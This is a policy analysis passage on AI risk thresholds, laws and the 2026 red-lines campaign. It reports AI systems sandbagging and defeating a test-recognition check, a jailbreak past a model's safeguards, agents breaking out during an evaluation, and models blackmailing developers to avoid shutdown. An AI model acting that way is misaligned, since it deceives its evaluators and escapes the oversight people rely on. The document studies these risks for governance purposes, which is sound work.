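Even a large trial has to use volunteers in place of terrorists and expert ratings in place of successful attacks. The volunteers may also use the model badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices with AI help, so a trial can understate what a more practised user would get. The Berkeley team recommends starting with cheap benchmark tests, followed by long sessions with domain experts if the scores are worrying. The experts should have a version of the model that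 doesn't require jailbreaking, and should be able to train it further or connect it to tools, as a determined attacker might. This makes evaluators less likely to miss an ability, but they still won't know how closely a volunteer resembles a terrorist.

### Models that underperform on purpose

All of these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Raman and colleagues could not find a method for detecting sandbagging that was mature enough to rely on, so they looked for the ability to tell a test from real use, which a model needs in order to underperform selectively.

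A model with no such ability should guess correctly half the time. The team provisionally sets the threshold at 60%, where it thinks a model has a "non-negligible" ability to mislead its evaluators. At that point, the developer should stop scaling up the model unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. The team wants developers to repeat the test often during training, so they notice the ability before the model can use it to hide anything.

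The 60% figure means little without a minimum number of questions. A model that guesses at random on 20 questions will get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time. On 100 questions, it will get at least 60 right only about 3% of the time. The threshold could also stop an honest model that is good at recognising tests, which is a serious drawback if that ability turns out to be common.

A deceptive model could also defeat the test by answering these questions at random, which would keep its score at 50% however much it understood. Raman and colleagues raise this problem but have no solution. They express high confidence in the table's description and much less in the number, and suggest that regulators rely mainly on the description.

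### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

In January 2026 the same five researchers and a new co-author, Charlotte Yuan, revisited one of their cyber thresholds, which concerns AI shifting attackers' methods faster than defences develop. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for treating thresholds as yes-or-no questions instead of estimating probabilities. They note that OpenAI's first framework had at least proposed a number, under which a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled the speed of key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that number, and the researchers do not know why.

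The Berkeley researchers propose calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a few possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from "email quality" to "employee clicks", for example, means the chance of a click depends on how good the email is. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

The Berkeley paper's case study is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. It cites an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of recipients clicked links in AI-written emails, about the same share as for emails written by human experts. The rate for ordinary phishing was 12%. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company's filter stops 90% of clumsy emails and 70% of expert-quality ones.

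- A clumsy email succeeds 1.2% of the time (0.10 × 0.12), and an expert-quality one 16.2% of the time (0.30 × 0.54).
- If one email in five is of expert quality, 4.2% of all emails succeed.
- If a new AI model raises that share to four in five, 13.2% succeed.
- If the company then improves its filter to stop 95% of expert-quality emails, the figure falls to 2.4%.

A regulator that set the limit at 10% would find the new model intolerable with the old filter and tolerable with the better one. A capability threshold would treat both cases alike, because the model's ability is the same. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. With the original figures, if an employee has clicked, there is a 77% chance that the email was of expert quality (3.24 ÷ 4.2), so an investigator would know where to look first.

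Bayesian networks suit this problem because they can combine test results, crime statistics and expert opinion, and do not need a long record of disasters. Engineers already use them for rare events such as ship collisions and chain reactions of accidents in chemical plants. But a network gives a precise-looking answer even when its inputs are guesses. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, that someone has to keep updating the network, and that there is no standard way to turn a test score into a probability. They built only small "toy" models, including a phishing diagram that is not meant as a working threshold.

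Murray and colleagues had gone further the month before. They built networks for nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated how the risk would change as models scored higher on two hacking benchmarks. Current AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine. Nine experts supplied the estimates for one kind of attack, and the team used language models instead of experts to produce estimates at scale. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that each step would succeed. The language models tended to predict less added risk than the experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but publishing them at least lets critics say which ones they dispute.

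Better estimates would not settle the most political question, which is what level of risk is intolerable. Jackson and colleagues write that deciding this "remains a societal, not statistical, challenge". In the phishing example, people would still have to choose the 10% threshold against which the network's 13.2% estimate is compared.

### Adoption

The Berkeley researchers wanted companies to act on thresholds set by outsiders. In June 2025, Newman, Raman and colleagues argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that models were approaching the companies' own limits. They cited Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. They called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

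Neither that article nor the January 2026 paper, which reviews the companies' cyber thresholds in detail, reports that any company, standards body or regulator has adopted Berkeley's figures. The centre's own guidance for developers, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), makes setting risk-tolerance thresholds a high priority, but all five researchers who wrote the recommendations are among its authors. Murray and colleagues cite the recommendations when they argue that benchmark scores are a poor substitute for measuring risk, which shows some influence on other researchers but does not oblige any developer to hold back a model.

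## Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have written numerical thresholds into statutes: 10²⁵ computing operations in the European Union, 10²⁶ in three American states, $500 million in revenue, and more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The compute and revenue figures determine which companies must give the authorities tests and paperwork, and the casualty figure determines which harms the paperwork must discuss. None of these figures marks the point at which a model becomes illegal.

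### What the EU forbids

The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which has applied since February 2025, is the closest thing to a set of red lines in AI law. It bans the sale or use of AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, or that predict from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. It also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

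These lines prohibit particular uses of AI, and most are unconditional. No safeguard makes that kind of social scoring lawful, for example. Others have exceptions, so police may use live facial recognition in public to look for missing people or to prevent a terrorist attack. The Act does not cover systems that serve purely military or national security purposes.

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite this list as proof that red lines already exist. They are right about surveillance, but the list doesn't mention engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure or systems that copy themselves. The Act relies on a different mechanism for those dangers, one that doesn't prohibit anything in advance.

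### The 10²⁵ presumption and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer of a designated or presumed systemic-risk model must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

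GPT-4 was probably already over the threshold, so crossing it was never meant to be treated as an emergency. The threshold works as the kind of first filter that Koessler and colleagues recommended.

The Act does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable. Under the Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, each signatory writes its own criteria for accepting each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The criteria are normally capability tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory then allows a safety margin and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

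The Code, like the Seoul pledge, lets companies choose their own limits, but it also requires them to justify their criteria to the Commission's AI Office, which no one could demand under the pledge. Two companies could still choose very different limits for the same danger and both comply with the Code.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no level of risk at which the Commission must use these powers, so the decision is left to its judgement.

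### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law of this kind. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

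The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
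- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These overlap heavily with the Beijing red lines, but the definition leaves out much that other proposals include. It excludes mass unemployment and discrimination. It also excludes a hundred separate poisonings with one victim each, because no single incident is large enough. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

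The casualty figure specifies how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. "Foreseeable and material" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. The definition's exclusion for public information is better drafted than most company frameworks. It applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to what a competitor's model will reveal.

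Posing a catastrophic risk is not itself an offence under SB 53. Suppose a company found that its new model gave expert-level help with anthrax, but its safety framework allowed release anyway. If the company published an honest description of its assessment on time, it could release the model without breaking SB 53, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

### What the states require

A large developer in California must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside assessors. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from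 models it uses internally. This reporting partly addresses a worry among researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues that companies would keep the most capable systems internal, where outsiders could not see them.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One type of incident, similar to the Beijing line on deception, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or injury, so until then a developer has no duty to report the theft as an incident under this law.

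The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005%, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. The fines apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

Under SB 53, a company that promised in Seoul to halt development at a certain threshold now breaks the law if its framework contains that promise and it continues anyway. The requirement is weak because the company can still rewrite the framework. It must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require the justification to be good. A developer approaching its own threshold could raise the threshold first, continue working and publish its justification a few weeks later.

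New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has almost the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines that rise to $3 million after the first violation. It also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement differs from a safety licence because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act sets no safety standard for accepting or rejecting it. The fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

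Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first of the three to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the developer must give the auditor unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

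This partly makes up for the lack of internal audits that Stelling and colleagues found in many companies' frameworks. But the auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, which mainly means following its own framework, so a company with a very lax framework could pass.

None of the three acts lets officials stop a model because it is too dangerous, though legislators had considered it. California's vetoed SB 1047 of 2024 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the final vote. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained a similar prohibition, but the amendments removed it. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's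 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was describing the whole bill, but her criticism also fits a ban on "unreasonable" risk, which has the same problem that the Beijing scientists had with "unduly".

### The letter of 12 June 2026

The US government used export controls, rather than any of these laws, when it forced a developer to withdraw its leading models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its newest models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone that night (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

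The cause was apparently a jailbreak. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

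The letter applied no published threshold. The nearest thing to a standard was its legal basis. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the letter's two legal provisions allows officials to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be diverted to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The regulations contain no test for when an AI model poses such a risk, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds to cover every foreign person worldwide. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that giving someone remote access to software was not an export.

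The federal government was preparing a threshold but had not yet set one. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

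The administration blamed Anthropic. A senior official cited the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and another said officials had spent hours "begging" it to cooperate. There is a reasonable case for acting without a published threshold, because a compute figure doesn't show whether a particular jailbreak works, and publishing the evidence could show attackers how to use it. If the danger was real, waiting for a formal rule could have been harmful.

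Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. This is an argument from marginal risk, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. Officials published neither their evidence nor their criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether Fable exceeded any sensible limit.

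The department loosened the controls in stages, letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrawing the licence requirement for both models by 1 July. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not say what level of risk would have been acceptable. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, and Mythos stayed limited to approved American organisations. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to.

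The promised federal framework has not made the standard clearer. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Mayer Brown notes that the department could publish a formal control once it has identified the technical features it is concerned about, which would at least tell other developers where the limit is.

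The table compares the letter with the laws. For the EU, the higher of the two amounts applies.

| Measure | What it measures | What crossing triggers | Who decides | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, prohibited practices | The purpose or effect of an AI system | A ban on sale and use | National authorities and courts | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU, general-purpose models | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | The developer sets acceptable risk; the Commission can intervene and order a withdrawal | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
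| California | Compute above 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million for most duties | A published framework, risk summaries and incident reports within 15 days | The developer sets its thresholds; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California, with reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement | As in California, with an office that can add reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
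| Illinois, audits from 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | As in California, with an auditor checking compliance | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| US export-control letter, June 2026 | Nothing published | A licence for access by any foreign national | The Commerce Department | For wilful violations, $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison |

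### Where the provisions came from

Several of these provisions resemble the scientists' statements, so it is tempting to credit the statements. The drafting records mostly point elsewhere.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, banned social scoring and harmful manipulation two years before the pause letter. The rules for general-purpose models came later, and the pause letter may have sped them up, but negotiators settled the 10²⁵ figure in December 2023, three months before the Beijing meeting. The preamble's mention of models "making copies of themselves" resembles the Beijing line on replication but closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments published in October 2023.

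The California Senate's analysis traces SB 53 to a report by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after he vetoed SB 1047. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was one of the group's three leaders, so scientists did influence the law, but through a report the governor had commissioned. The bill's sponsors matched its main provisions to the report's recommendations one by one: published safety protocols, risk assessments before release, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, also described the bill as an attempt to codify the working group's recommendations.

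The casualty figure did not come from a declaration either. An earlier analysis for the California Assembly gave the threshold as more than 100 people and included outside audits from 2030. A later Assembly analysis gave it as more than 50, and the final law does not require audits. None of the scientists' statements contains either number, and the law's findings do not explain the one it uses.

The evidence that the Seoul pledge influenced state laws is stronger than the evidence that the open letters did. According to the findings in California's SB 53, major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks but did not all report consistently, and the bill's sponsors described the required protocols as in line with commitments the companies had already made. But three leading developers had frameworks before the pledge, so California might have had a model to copy without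 it. New York and Illinois add little independent evidence, because New York amended its act to match California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows both.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, signed the Global Call, as did Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, who had worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament. Their signatures show that they agree with the campaign, but it launched too late to have shaped either law. The AI Act had already been in force for a year, and legislators last amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, before the opening of the UN session where the campaign launched. Any influence would have run from the laws to the campaign, which cites the AI Act's bans as a precedent.

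It is harder to tell whether the IDAIS scientists influenced the executive order of June 2026. The order's cyber threshold and period of early government access resemble what the scientists had asked for in London that April. But they wanted binding rules, while the order set up a voluntary scheme with a classified test and does not mention them.

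## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and its 2026 deadline

None of those laws sets a limit that holds in every country. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on such limits within fifteen months. Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call at a high-level meeting of the United Nations on 22 September 2025.

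The text warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, large-scale manipulation and a loss of human control. Its one demand is that governments reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and make sure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers chose an early date because they expected political and technical options to shrink. Their evidence includes forecasts that AI systems might be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median guess of 2027.

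Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) listed more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed. The signatories include the economist Joseph Stiglitz; two former presidents, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland; and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty.

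Several senior people at AI companies signed too, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. But Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Unlike the extinction statement, which all three had signed, this text called for binding government limits on their companies.

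### Ten examples and no official list

The campaign never said which red lines it wanted. Its FAQ gives examples but adds that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The examples on use, in simplified wording, are:

- Nuclear command: nobody may give an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons or make critical command decisions.
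- Autonomous weapons: nobody may use weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability.
- Surveillance: nobody may use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.
- Impersonation: nobody may deploy a system that makes users believe they are talking to a human.
- Children: nobody may use AI to generate child sexual abuse material or to draw minors into hidden or manipulative interactions.
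- Persuasion: nobody may use a system that persuades better than human experts to manipulate large populations.

The examples on behaviour are:

- Cyberattacks: no uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.
- Weapons of mass destruction: no deployment of systems that help people develop them.
- Replication: no systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.
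- Termination: no systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, these red lines are the "lowest common denominator" because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. That is plausible for nuclear command, since the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. It is less plausible for mass surveillance. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation opposes the practice, but some of the 193 states that adopted the text run very large surveillance systems, and endorsing a recommendation is a much smaller commitment than accepting inspections.

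The wording on replication is slightly better than the Beijing text's because it drops the confusing requirement of human "assistance". But the termination line creates a new problem. Read literally, it would arguably prohibit most capable open-weight models, including those of Z.ai, which signed the call, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release.

One part of the cyber example is close to measurable. It would cover an agent that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Suppose an agent finds 100 such flaws a month and the software's makers fix 80. The backlog grows by 20 a month, so the agent crosses the red line. If the makers hire more engineers and fix 110, the same agent no longer crosses it. That may be sensible, but a developer could not tell from its own tests whether it was allowed to release the model.

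Leaving the list open probably helped the organisers gather so many signatures, as keeping to a single sentence had helped the Center for AI Safety in May 2023. The drawback is that no government has had to accept or reject anything specific.

### A treaty, national licences and inspectors

The organisers are more specific about enforcement and outline three levels of it. A treaty would harmonise the rules so companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would write the treaty into their own law, license and audit advanced systems, and punish violations severely. An impartial technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write the audit protocols and independently check companies and countries.

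This answer is fuller than those in most earlier statements because it includes a test, a decision-maker and a penalty. The middle level is the only one a government could introduce alone, and neither the EU nor the three American states with frontier AI laws license models for safety. The organisers suggest a role in the third level for the international network of government AI safety institutes. That network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that suggests joint research more than inspection.

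### What the experts in London disagreed about

The campaign held six workshops in its first six months, two in France and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. The organisers report that the same six dangers came up "independently" every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is weak evidence of convergence, because the campaign convened all the workshops and its own examples cover all six dangers.

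The London workshop, held in December 2025 during the Athens Roundtable conference, is the best documented. The 76 experts spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them, and The Future Society analysed the transcripts with the help of software. It warns that the red lines in its report "do not represent full consensus", only ideas that drew notable support, so readers can't tell how many people backed each one.

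Some of these lines go further than the campaign's examples. One would ban AI systems from updating their own parameters while in use. Another would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial services. AI could recommend actions in power grids and water systems but never carry them out without a person. Courts could not let AI decide criminal sentences.

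Some participants wanted strict bans for children, while others thought that broad restrictions would violate children's freedom of expression and keep them from learning to live with AI. Manipulation works slowly and affects people differently, so several participants feared that regulators would never act if they waited for the "quantifiable evidence" that industry demands.

The participants also disagreed about where to negotiate. For autonomous weapons, several favoured the existing UN talks, but others expected non-democratic states to block or weaken the result. For biological and chemical weapons, several preferred to extend the existing treaties through court rulings, because a new treaty might be weaker.

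Participants agreed more about the campaign's main demand. They broadly thought that governments would avoid binding international limits, and that putting red lines into procurement rules, financing and the regulation of particular industries was more practical. They also thought that durable enforcement could come only after governments had settled the red lines. The Future Society deserves credit for publishing these unfavourable views less than a year after it helped to launch the campaign, which calls for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026.

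### The planned route

The organisers had proposed several steps that could lead to an agreement:

1. A group of willing countries would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS.
2. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which lines were clear and verifiable.
3. States would endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026.
4. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would consult widely and summarise a set of lines at its July meeting in Geneva.
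5. By the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations.

The organisers' plan fell short of their call for a working agreement by the end of the year. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would only have been starting negotiations by then.

The Delhi step almost certainly failed. The campaign's account of its progress mentions a workshop it held during the summit, but no red line that any state endorsed there. The account includes successes as small as a UNESCO working group, so the organisers are very unlikely to have left out a government endorsement.

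The Geneva meeting drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on human rights law. The joint statement by the G77 group of developing countries and China did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The delegations proposed very little about a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace or security. They repeatedly raised access to the technology, which is a reasonable priority for a country that has no AI industry to restrain. The Dialogue will meet again in May 2027, after the campaign's deadline.

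The scientific panel looked like a better prospect, because its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, had both signed the call. It published its first brief on 21 September 2026, but the brief was about an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes a "traditional model of safeguarding" that is breaking down, and does not mention red lines. The panel's mandate is to write reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so it probably could not list things to prohibit, though it might be able to report on which prohibitions could be verified.

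France made AI safety a priority of its 2026 G7 presidency, according to the campaign, and one of the workshops took place at a G7-labelled conference. But InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reported that in September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was still asking the G7 to get more involved. This suggests the group had not yet taken the lead.

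### The call by Finland and Norway

The closest equivalent to the joint ministerial statement came from Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September, the same day as the scientific panel's brief. It was signed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, 32 states had joined by November.

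They ask companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment, and ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

This is a real step towards the third level of the campaign's enforcement scheme, but it doesn't prohibit anything. Nobody has specified the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and crossing one would lead to a meeting. The signatories deliberately avoided asking for a slowdown. Stubb personally favours a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN.

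The United States, China, Britain, France and India did not sign at the launch. Britain's prime minister preferred to work out safety standards in the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). ChannelNews also suspected that some absent governments wanted to lead on their own text. France did so in November with the Paris Call, covered in a later section.

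Two days after the Nordic text appeared, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI at France's request. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council to start with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states verify whether others were keeping their commitments. Amodei had not signed the Global Call, but he proposed a specific red line to the one UN body that can bind all members, which the campaign had avoided doing.

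### American opposition

Transformer predicted on the day of the launch that the call would probably change little in practice, mainly because of the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan supports cooperation among like-minded nations, but says that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. Senator Ted Cruz wanted Congress to "counter excessive foreign regulation".

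The campaign cites the same Action Plan as evidence that red lines are gaining support, because the plan calls for an "evaluation ecosystem". The organisers describe this as a basis on which "we can set thresholds", but the idea of thresholds is theirs. A government can pay for better tests and still refuse a treaty that sets the consequences when a model fails one.

American opposition was partial. The UN set up the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, and the campaign reports that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails for AI at a summit in 2026. But that September, the administration responded to the risks by making an agreement with company executives, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation.

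Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement that neither joined would not cover most of the companies it was meant to restrain. Other countries could still make compliance a condition of selling to their citizens. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued for doing this with the principles of the Paris Call.

### Two UN officials

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that countries that host AI or are in its supply chains should "at a minimum" come together around "agreed red lines" (Citizen Digital, *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, 2026). He was asking for a much smaller group than the whole UN, which is sensible because a few countries could stop most frontier development if they agreed to.

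He also offered his own standard, that an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Both have happened in some form. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, cites the Hugging Face incident for the escape and published evaluations from more than one laboratory for the blackmail.

Türk's standard is easier to apply than most of the campaign's examples, since investigators can establish whether a model has escaped. But an escape depends on the laboratory's security as well as on the model. The UN's scientific panel concluded that the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. A fairly weak model in a badly secured laboratory could therefore fail Türk's test while a stronger, better-secured model passes.

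He called for "cast iron guarantees" and independent verification, according to WAM's *UN calls on countries hosting AI technologies, supply chains to work together* (2026). He did not ask anyone to switch off the systems that had failed. In a statement a week later, he asked companies to monitor their models more closely and share what they learn from incidents, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*.

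António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set a new deadline on 23 November. At the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, which he hosted with Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, he called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wanted the framework ready within a year, with independent oversight. It would bring together safety tests, standards and the reporting of serious incidents across borders.

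Guterres's envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained beforehand that the framework would be a structure countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres wanted compatible national approaches instead of a single model, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to hold governments to his date.

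Of the suggestions made in Bridgetown, Mottley's most resembles a red line. She wanted Barbados to buy AI systems only on the condition that it could switch them off. This is close to the campaign's termination example and uses procurement, as the experts in London had recommended. A small country can secure this condition without waiting for a treaty if the seller wants the contract enough.

### Momentum and its causes

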